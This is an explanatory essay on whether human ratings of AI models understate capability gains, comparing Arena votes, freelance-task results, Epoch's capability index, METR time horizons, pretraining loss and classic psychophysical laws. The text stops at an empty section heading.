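# Do human judges perceive AI capability gains on a compressed scale?

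## What a compressed scale means and how it could arise

People judge progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly by what AI systems produce. They vote for the better of two answers on a public website, fill in rating scales, or form an impression over months of use at work. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that companies watch user ratings for signs that a release has gone wrong, buyers choose models from leaderboards built on votes, and developers train new models on human verdicts. But people might see real differences between models as smaller than they are, especially among the strongest models, just as a candle transforms a dark room but makes little difference in a bright one. The laws of Weber and Fechner describe this effect for weight and brightness. It is hard to tell whether something similar happens with AI, partly because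 several other things also make ratings look flat.

Claude Opus 5.5 and the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2, both sold by Anthropic, illustrate the problem. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found Fable not appreciably better for everyday household uses and recommended it for difficult, very complex or long tasks. Voters on Arena, a public website where people vote blind between answers from two AI models, seem to agree about the everyday uses. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed Opus 5.5 at 1,507 and Fable 5.2 at 1,502 on its "everyday chat" board. At that gap, the higher-rated model wins about 51 of every 100 votes that pick a winner. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the rankings, gives margins of error of 6 and 9 points, both larger than the 5-point gap, so the two models are effectively tied.

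Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are far apart on hard work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, and human evaluators score each result against the work of a paid professional, as described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In the results published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 did at least as well as the professional on 41.3% of projects and Opus 5.5 on about 21%. An older pair shows a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 are one point apart on Arena, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 4.17% and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5 had stronger scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps) in that test, so some of the gap is not due to the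 model.

People did the scoring in the freelance index, so human judges can evidently see differences of this kind under some conditions. It is unclear at what point these differences are lost under other conditions.

### From capability to a published score

Judges see a model's capability only through its answers, and most requests do not require much of it. Two models of very different strength can both write a good recipe for lentil soup. The Arena boards for other kinds of work partly support this. On the board for agents, where models use tools over many steps, 凤凰网 lists Fable 5.2 at 27.44% and Opus 5.5 at 19.12%. These percentages measure net improvement, in different units from the chat ratings, so the two cannot be compared directly. On the board for building web pages, the models are nearly level again, at 1,824 and 1,819.

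Many users never see a stronger model's answers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than people would expect. He quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who contrasted that mode, which fumbles simple questions, with OpenAI's paid coding model, which can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) also reports Karpathy's remark that many people let a single session with the free version of ChatGPT define their view of AI.

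Then the judge has to notice what is good or bad in the answer. In Chen and colleagues' model, the quality a voter perceives depends on the answer, the task, and how carefully the voter reads. For example, a tenant who reads two draft leases may think both are fine, while a lawyer would see that one contains an unenforceable clause.

Next, the judge turns a perception into a verdict, which tends not to record the size of the difference. Arena offers four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. A judge who finds A slightly better presses the same button as one who finds it vastly better. The verdict may also rest on something other than the stated criteria. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, noted that Opus 5.5 narrowly beat Fable 5.2, by 1,800 to 1,785, in the head-to-head ranking of AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, even though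 Fable more often met the written requirements.

Finally, the website Arena pools thousands of votes into one rating for each model. The rating depends on how often the model beats others, so easy prompts dilute the effect of hard ones. If two models are evenly matched on nine prompts in ten, and the stronger one wins every vote on the tenth, it wins 55% of votes overall. Readers of the leaderboard see a slight edge and can't tell that the weaker model never wins on some prompts.

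### Compression and its look-alikes

*Compression* means that equal gains on a specified measure of capability raise human judgments by less and less as capability rises. For example, if a judge's ratings follow the logarithm of a model's score and rise by one point when the score goes from 10 to 20, the score must reach 40 before they rise by another point.

The word "named" matters in this definition because whether ratings look compressed depends on the measure they are plotted against. Plotting the same ratings against the logarithm of C gives a straight line, so the compression disappears although nobody's judgment has changed. Actual measures of AI differ in a similar way. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, has risen in roughly a straight line. The time horizon of the evaluation group METR, the length of the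 tasks a model can complete, in human working time, has risen exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the two graphs are "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". Ratings that rose exactly in line with Epoch's index would look badly compressed against METR's time horizon.

Compression in this sense occurs in the judgment itself, when a judge can see that the work differs and holds it to a steady standard but still perceives the later step as smaller. Ratings can also flatten for other reasons. With a *task ceiling*, the tasks are too easy to show a difference, so better systems look alike however good the judge is. With *limited discrimination*, the work differs but the judge lacks the skill, time or information to see it. With *reference drift*, the judge's standard for good or bad work shifts, so that the judge rates a better model more harshly. A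 rating scale with few categories can also hide a difference that the judge did perceive.

All of these can produce the same numbers. For example, three models, X, Y and Z, might score 20, 40 and 60 on a given test and receive average user ratings of 3.0, 4.0 and 4.2 out of five. In the ratings, the step from Y to Z looks a fifth as large as the step from X to Y.

| Cause | How the averages of 3.0, 4.0 and 4.2 come about | What would bring the gap back |
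|---|---|---|
| Compression | Users see every difference, rate in decimals and keep one standard. The step from X to Y feels like a whole point, the step from Y to Z like a fifth of one. | None of the remedies below |
| Task ceiling | On the nine tasks in ten that are easy, the models earn 3.2, 4.2 and 4.2. On the hard tenth they earn 1.2, 2.2 and 4.2. | Harder tasks |
| Limited discrimination | All tasks are hard. Nine judges in ten give 3.2, 4.2 and 4.2. The tenth, an expert, gives 1.2, 2.2 and 4.2. | Expert judges, or more time |
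| Reference drift | By one steady standard the models would earn 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0. Users rate Z a year after X and Y, and by then mark everything 0.8 lower. | Rating all three in the same month |
| Coarse scale | Four users in five privately think 2.9, 3.6 and 4.3, and the fifth thinks 3.2, 3.9 and 4.6. The form accepts only whole numbers. | A scale with decimals |

For Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, a task ceiling is probably the main cause of the flatness, since human evaluators do separate Anthropic's models on hard projects. But those evaluators also had a professional's finished work for comparison, which people voting on chat answers don't have. Limited discrimination could therefore explain some of the flatness, and the two sets of scores don't rule out a little true compression as well.

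### Absolute and relative judgment

A traveller who lifts a suitcase and calls it heavy is making an *absolute judgment*, which compares one item with a standard held in mind. Saying which of two suitcases is heavier is a *relative judgment*. After a week of moving furniture, the traveller may no longer call the first suitcase heavy, but will still be able to tell which of two is heavier as well as before.

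Arena's buttons collect both absolute and comparative judgments, and Chen and colleagues model how the two combine. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives them, and r the quality an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. The voter presses "both are bad" when the larger of q_a and q_b falls below r, and otherwise prefers the answer with the higher q. A higher r leads to more rejections but doesn't change which of two given answers the voter prefers. It could still change the ranking of the models, because it removes some comparisons from the pool that ends with a winner. The expectation that the ranking holds comes from psychology, since choosing between two things in view doesn't require a remembered standard that could drift.

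In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarized, Gostev, of Arena, observed that a benchmark reaches its ceiling once models have solved all its questions, but preferences have no fixed ceiling because users can go on telling better responses from worse. However, a relative judgment doesn't show whether either response is good enough to use. The better of two jokes may still not be worth telling, and a model could rise in a preference ranking for years while remaining useless for some purposes.

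Everyday impressions of progress fall between direct comparisons of two models and ratings of a single model. Someone who says that AI has barely improved this year is comparing a current model with their memory of an older one, and that memory can drift like any other standard.

### Order and size

Finishing places in a race form an *ordinal scale*, which gives only order. The runner in second place may be a fraction of a second behind the winner or a minute behind. Degrees Celsius form an *interval scale*, on which equal numerical gaps represent equal differences, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. But 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. Statements about multiples require a *ratio scale*, which also has a true zero.

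Lewis gives examples to show that abilities seldom have natural units. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Zinedine Zidane was a better footballer than the average professional, who is better than a child on the playground, but neither gap has a natural unit. Sprinting is an exception, since someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional.

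Compression is a claim about the size of steps, so the measures of capability and of human judgment must both show how large differences are, not just their order. Star ratings may not do this, since a user's step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Arena's ratings are better in this respect, because a given gap always corresponds to the same odds of winning a vote, but they can still be misread. The newsletter article *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* inferred that performance differences among leading models are shrinking because the Arena gap between the first and tenth model fell from 11.9 percent to 5.4 percent between 2024 and 2025. But a percentage of an Arena rating has no meaning, since adding 1,000 to every model's rating would lower all the percentages without changing any predicted vote. A narrowing gap in points does mean that voters prefer the first model over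 the tenth less often than before, but the votes alone cannot show whether the models' abilities also drew closer.

Lewis concludes that no existing measure of AI is a true interval scale of capability. If that is right, nobody can show that judgments are compressed relative to capability itself. Judgments can still be compressed relative to a specific measure that someone has reason to care about.

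### What would count as evidence

One way to test for compression is to compare ratings of successive models with a specific measure, such as the share of freelance projects each model completes, and see whether equal gains on the measure come with smaller and smaller gains in ratings. The ratings and the measure should cover the same work, so that a task ceiling isn't mistaken for compression. The ratings should also all date from the same period, so that reference drift isn't mistaken for it.

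Other designs don't need a measure of capability. One is to show the same pair of models to two groups of judges. The true gap is the same for both groups, so if only one group separates the models, the difference must come from the judging. *Studying the Frontier*, which Arena published when it was still called LMArena, reports a similar comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 score 1,460 and 1,465 on general prompts, but 1,545 and 1,440 on the hardest prompts from expert users, a gap at which Opus wins about 65% of decisive votes. This result is suggestive, but it has an obvious weakness because the prompts changed along with the voters. A cleaner test would give both groups identical answers to identical prompts. It would also use a series of pairs, from weak models to strong ones, to show whether judges miss more of the gap between stronger models.

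Judges can also change while the models stay the same. Chen and colleagues compared blind votes on the same pairs of *frozen models* at different dates. A frozen model is a version that does not change, such as a dated snapshot. Because the models were fixed, any trend in the votes must come from the voters, their prompts or the website, and the researchers could test the last two separately. This design is well suited to detecting reference drift, but it cannot by itself show that the perceived steps between models shrink.

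Judgments may also stretch differences, so that small gains look large. A program that crashes on its final step is worthless to the client, and one small repair makes it worth paying for. Side-by-side votes can also stretch differences, since a model whose answers are always a little better may win nearly every time. As Lewis points out, beating a rival 99.9% of the time on a coding test would not make a model a thousand times better at coding. The Remote Labor Index counts a project only if the result is at least as good as the professional's, so a modest all-round improvement could carry many projects over that threshold at once. The jump from 21% to 41% may therefore overstate the gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, while the five-point difference on Arena may understate it.

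## Measures of AI capability and why they disagree

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI scores Opus 4.6 at 155 and Opus 4.5 at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain the best models were then making about every four months. Lewis cites time horizons on METR's tasks of 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 293 minutes for Opus 4.5. A programmer who switched to the new model and found it a bit better would have been about right by the ECI but badly wrong by the time horizon. Whether that impression was compressed therefore depends on the measure, because each one scales the gaps between models differently.

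### From benchmark percentages to ECI

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the simplest measure of a model is the percentage it gets right. This percentage tells us little near the top and bottom of the range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind ECI, point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy older test. (o1 and o3 are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.)

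ECI combines many benchmarks so that some of them are always at the right difficulty. Ho and colleagues assume that model *m* has a single capability C_m, that benchmark *b* has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and that the score follows an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

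In Lewis's example, the slope is 1, so a model scoring 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one scoring 27% is 1 unit below, a gap of 3 units. With a slope of 2, the same scores would be only 1.5 units apart. With a slope of 1, moving from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% each raise the index by one unit, though the percentage-point gains shrink from 23 to 15 to 7. Near the top, percentages are therefore compressed relative to the index even when no human judges are involved.

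Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched all the scores together. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if one adds a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiplies them all by a positive constant and divides the slopes by it. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 in the paper and scores 150 on Epoch's published scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

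The best models in the paper improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, although the formula contains no dates. In newer data, Epoch AI finds two linear trends, with gains of 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models since September 2024.

A single number doesn't show some differences in performance between benchmarks. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The number is also statistically uncertain, and Barry (2026) tries to estimate that uncertainty better in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Epoch's 90% intervals are 148.0 to 152.7 for Opus 4.5 and 153.3 to 156.6 for Opus 4.6. They don't overlap, so the newer model is very likely better on the index, but the gap could easily be 2 points or 8.

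### Time horizon

METR's time horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve of this form:

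probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, β is the steepness, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a one-in-three chance of succeeding on a four-hour task and a one-in-five chance on an eight-hour task. The horizon is not the time an AI spends working, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

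Time horizons have grown exponentially, but the estimated growth rate depends on the tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's time horizon to GPT-4's therefore more than doubled, although neither model had changed.

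Estimates of very long horizons are especially uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take people. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours with that set of tasks are unreliable. Statistical choices also matter, though less. In March, METR (2026) estimated that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10–15%.

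Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). By their formula, each additional 0.19 units of capability doubles the horizon, and a year's typical gain of 0.55 units multiplies it by 7.6. This is why the graph of capability scores over time is straight and the graph of time horizons curves upward, even though both mostly reflect the same progress.

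Equal steps on a logarithmic time-horizon axis can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

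### Pretraining loss

Before a language model learns to act as an assistant, developers train it to predict text, one fragment at a time. This stage is called *pretraining*. *Pretraining loss* shows how badly the model predicts text that it hasn't seen. If the model gave the correct fragments the probabilities p_1 to p_N, then:

loss = −(log p_1 + … + log p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A perplexity of 2 is the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely options.

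In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses on its internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the logarithm is natural, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between those two points. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

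Pretraining loss also improved at different times from the other measures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 appear to have similar losses, though they are almost three years apart and score 126 and 153 on Epoch's ECI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. ECI sped up much less. Its top score rose from 156.2 in early February to 162.5 in early June, a rate of about 18 points a year, compared with 14 before. If loss were the standard, a user whose impressions followed ECI exactly would therefore seem to have exaggerated progress before 2026 and underrated it since.

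Loss disagrees with other measures of capability mainly because it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results, has greatly improved models whose loss barely changed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that show this. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and The Rupture Brief both report that GPT-4o and o1 have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

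According to *Epoch AI*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic's index is its own version of ECI, built mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The table gives both sets of scores, along with the time horizons that Ho and colleagues' formula predicts from their capability scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index | Predicted time horizon (GPT-4o = 1) |
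|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 | 3.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 | 6.6 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 | 15 |

Whether a person's judgment of AI progress is compressed depends on the measure it is compared with. A user might feel that o3 improved on o1 half as much as o1 improved on GPT-4o. On Epoch's index, the second gain is only about a third as large as the first, so the user exaggerates the later progress. On the predicted time horizons, the second gain is more than one and a half times as large as the first, so the same judgment is compressed. Measured by loss, o1 barely improved on GPT-4o.

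### Should companies use loss to limit AI development?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods for building modern AI use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of text. If so, the predictor's quality, as measured by its loss, is a better guide to where AI is going than a collection of tests for particular skills. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

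Loss doesn't hit a ceiling, as a test does once models solve all its questions, and it can indicate a stronger model before reinforcement learning has brought out its abilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for this reason, and released Anthropic's own loss curve in response.

But Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and it depends on training and testing choices that a company could adjust to get a more favorable number. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that companies measure loss on different private data, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights. Kaplan would rather combine several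 measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on how far they could lower loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, because companies that couldn't lower their loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would leave even more progress unaffected by the limit.

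The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that OpenAI's test on code might distort the trend, because newer models train on more code. Ivanov's data partly ease this concern because perplexity on code, web text and other material gave similar results. But the data don't show whether OpenAI's own sharp drop in 2026 has another explanation. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on.

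### The argument that capability has no good axis

Lewis argues that the problem is more fundamental than choosing among imperfect measures. Lewis's starting point is that claims about the pace of progress are claims about sizes. Saying that AI is accelerating, or that a new model was a small improvement, requires an interval scale, while saying that AI is growing exponentially or has become ten times as capable requires a ratio scale.

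The next premise is about inferring capability from a measurement. A maths test measures how well someone answers its questions, which in turn reflects how good they are at maths. These links can be loose when the claim is only about which person is better, as long as higher scores tend to go with greater ability. But a claim about how much better requires links almost as strict as physical laws, and Lewis holds that no measure of AI meets this standard.

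The size of each step in ECI depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. Other curves fit the benchmark data about as well, though Lewis admits that changing the curve would not alter the overall pattern much. A more serious problem is that researchers design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. Since 2024, many new benchmarks have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the skills reasoning models are good at. These benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Part of the faster rise in ECI since 2024 may therefore come from the new benchmarks.

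METR's time horizons seem to confirm the faster rise, but Lewis suspects that they share the flaw. METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the longer ones probably separate models more sharply. Steady improvement would then look like an acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. This is plausible but not proven, and reasoning models arrived at about the same time, so the acceleration may be real.

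Lewis also questions whether longer time horizons should count as proportionally greater capability. People may need exponentially more time as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might need an hour to answer a question that would take a layperson weeks of study, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times better at maths. If the time people need grows like this, steady gains in ability produce exponential gains in time horizon.

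The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes, more than the 293 minutes that all previous progress in AI had achieved. Taken literally, the exponential therefore implies that a minor new version was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd.

Lewis considers the reply that human intuitions might be logarithmic, like our sense of brightness, so that people don't feel exponential growth even when it is real. Lewis doubts this, partly because METR chose time horizon as an intuitive measure. Lewis also finds it absurd that, on this view, a model could be a thousand times better than the average physicist and still be nowhere near discovering general relativity. But this second objection relies on people's impressions to decide which scale is right. It assumes that those impressions are accurate, so it can't show whether they are compressed.

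### What survives if only the order is known?

If Lewis is right that we know only which models are better, and not by how much, then the capabilities of three successive models could equally well be 1, 2 and 4 or 1, 2 and 2.5. The second step is larger than the first in one case and smaller in the other. We therefore could not support claims that depend on comparing the steps, such as "progress has sped up", "the last release was a smaller advance than the one before" and "people's ratings are compressed relative to true capability".

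Many other claims still hold. Opus 4.6 is better than Opus 4.5, and the best models of 2026 are better than those of 2023. A judge who prefers the weaker of two models has made a mistake, whatever the size of the gap. If experts can use a set of answers to tell two models apart and laypeople can't, the laypeople are missing something. We can also say that a model has solved a problem that no earlier model could.

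Sometimes the measures even rank models in different orders. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o1, which makes it the better predictor of text, but o1 scores higher on both indexes. The ranking of two models is most reliable when the measures agree on it.

The argument also doesn't rule out claims about a specific measure. An employer may want to know how long a job an AI can take on, rather than how capable it is in general, and hours have a true zero and equal units. Lewis grants that time horizon might work as a rough measure of economic usefulness, because employers pay for labour by the hour. Someone could therefore test whether each additional hour of time horizon raises ratings by less than the one before.

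### Are the steep charts exaggerated?

People who are unimpressed by new models may be judging them accurately, and the charts may exaggerate the progress. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data fit a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and should slow after that. Their curve missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

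However, the comparison is biased towards their curve, because it has an extra parameter and they fitted it directly to the horizons in minutes. METR fitted its line to the logarithms, where an error on a short horizon counts as much as the same percentage error on a long one. METR also warns that when data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

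Newer results make this curve unlikely. This kind of S-curve grows fastest at its turning point, where it reaches half its final height. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed turning point with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the final height should be at most about 4.6 hours, or 7.1 hours after adjusting for METR's newer tasks. Opus 4.6, released the day after Ge and colleagues submitted their paper, reached about 12 hours. The low end of its 95% interval is 5.3 hours, which is below the adjusted limit, so this result doesn't completely rule out the adjusted curve.

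Ge and colleagues also offered a more elaborate model, in which overall capability is the product of a base model's strength and its reasoning ability. They estimated that growth in base models' strength peaked in November 2024. OpenAI's losses matched this estimate until early 2026, when they began to fall much faster. Ge and colleagues allowed for this by noting that new breakthroughs could sustain exponential growth.

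*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons estimated from ECI scores with the lengths of real tasks that models complete at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the estimate is 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes.

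A large gap is unsurprising. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while work inside a company depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of existing code. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, and that AI does worse when people judge the whole result. Naam's estimates also extend beyond the range in which METR trusts its measurements.

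If real tasks were always 33 times shorter than METR's, both lengths would still double equally often. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's real task lengths grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts would predict. If that continues, people in such jobs will be right to see less progress than METR's chart suggests. A few months of data from one company can't show whether it will.

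METR itself has begun to test messier work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

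Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because it works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A programmer and a philosopher could therefore form very different impressions of the same new model, each accurate for their own work.

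## Laboratory findings on how people judge size and quality

Since the 1840s, psychologists have measured how people judge size. They began with weights, lights and sounds, whose true size an instrument can give on an agreed measure. The suspicion that people see AI progress on a compressed scale comes from this research, but not all the findings point to compression.

### Weber's law and Fechner's logarithm

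Suppose someone lifts two weights, one of 100 grams and one slightly heavier, and has to pick the heavier one. If the heavier weight is 101 grams, they are nearly guessing. If it is 105 grams, they are right 75% of the time. Those 5 grams are the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest difference that judges detect at a set rate. The rate is a convention, and 75% is popular because it is halfway between guessing and perfect reliability, as *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) notes. They would still do a little better than chance with a difference of 3 grams, so there is no sharp line below which two weights feel identical.

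The physiologist Ernst Weber found that the just noticeable difference grows in proportion to the weight. If it is 5 grams at 100 grams, it is 10 grams at 200 grams and 50 grams at a kilogram:

ΔI = k × I

*I* is the intensity of the stimulus (here, the weight), ΔI is the just noticeable difference, and *k* is the Weber fraction (here, 0.05). The law is roughly right over the middle range of many senses. It fails for very faint stimuli, and people tell loud sounds apart slightly better than it predicts.

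Weber's law concerns which weights people can tell apart, not how heavy a weight feels. To get from one to the other, the usual derivation of Gustav Fechner's law adds an assumption: every just noticeable difference feels equally large. Start at the lightest weight a person can feel, I_0, and go up by one just noticeable difference at a time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 + k, so after *m* steps:

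I = I_0 × (1 + k)^m, and therefore m = log(I / I_0) / log(1 + k)

If each step adds the same amount of felt heaviness, the sensation *S* is proportional to the number of steps:

S = c × log(I / I_0)

With a Weber fraction of 0.05, going from 100 to 200 grams takes about 14 just-noticeable steps, and so does going from 200 to 400. By Fechner's law, the two increases therefore feel equal, although the second adds twice as much weight.

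Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, argue that Fechner never derived the law this way. He assumed that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio, and that felt differences add up. The felt difference between 100 and 200 grams plus the felt difference between 200 and 400 grams must then equal the felt difference between 100 and 400 grams. If F(r) is the felt difference for a ratio *r*, then F(2) + F(2) = F(4), and in general F(r) + F(s) = F(r × s), which is true only if F is a logarithm. This derivation doesn't use just noticeable differences, but it does need the assumption about ratios. Dzhafarov and Colonius also show that this assumption, Weber's law and the equal size of just noticeable differences are logically independent, since each can be true when the other two are false. Confirming Weber's law in an experiment therefore doesn't confirm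 the logarithm.

### Stevens's power law

The psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people for the sizes directly. In his method of *magnitude estimation*, an experimenter might show a light, call its brightness 10, and ask for a number for every other light. A light that seems twice as bright should get 20. The averages usually fitted a power law:

S = c × I^n

The exponent *n* varies with the kind of stimulus. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law* lists an exponent of 0.33 for the brightness of a patch of light in the dark. Perceived brightness is therefore compressed, and doubling the light makes it look only 1.26 times as bright. The exponent for muscle force is 1.7, so doubling the force of a squeeze makes it feel 3.25 times as strong. For the length of a line the exponent is 1, so a line twice as long looks twice as long.

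Fechner held that equal ratios of stimuli produce equal differences in sensation, while Stevens (1957), in *On the psychophysical law*, held that they produce equal ratios of sensation. In Stevens's law, the exponent for lifted weights is 1.45, so 200 grams feels 2.7 times as heavy as 100 grams. If Weber's law also holds, the just noticeable difference at 200 grams feels 2.7 times as large as the one at 100 grams, and Fechner's assumption that all just noticeable differences feel equal is false. A person can thus find it harder to notice 5 extra grams on a heavier weight and still feel heaviness rise at an increasing rate.

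*A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) distinguishes Weber's law, which measures discrimination, from Stevens's law, which describes the form of the perceived scale. People who invoke Weber's law to explain a muted reaction to a new AI model tend to confuse the two. Users may fail to notice a small improvement in a strong model even if they don't perceive large improvements as small.

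Stevens's numbers have problems too. If a listener makes a second tone twice as loud as the first, and a third tone three times as loud as the second, the third should match a tone the listener makes six times as loud as the first. In experiments it doesn't, so people don't use "twice" or "six times" in their ordinary mathematical sense. Averages also hide large differences between individuals.

### Why ratings and numerical estimates disagree

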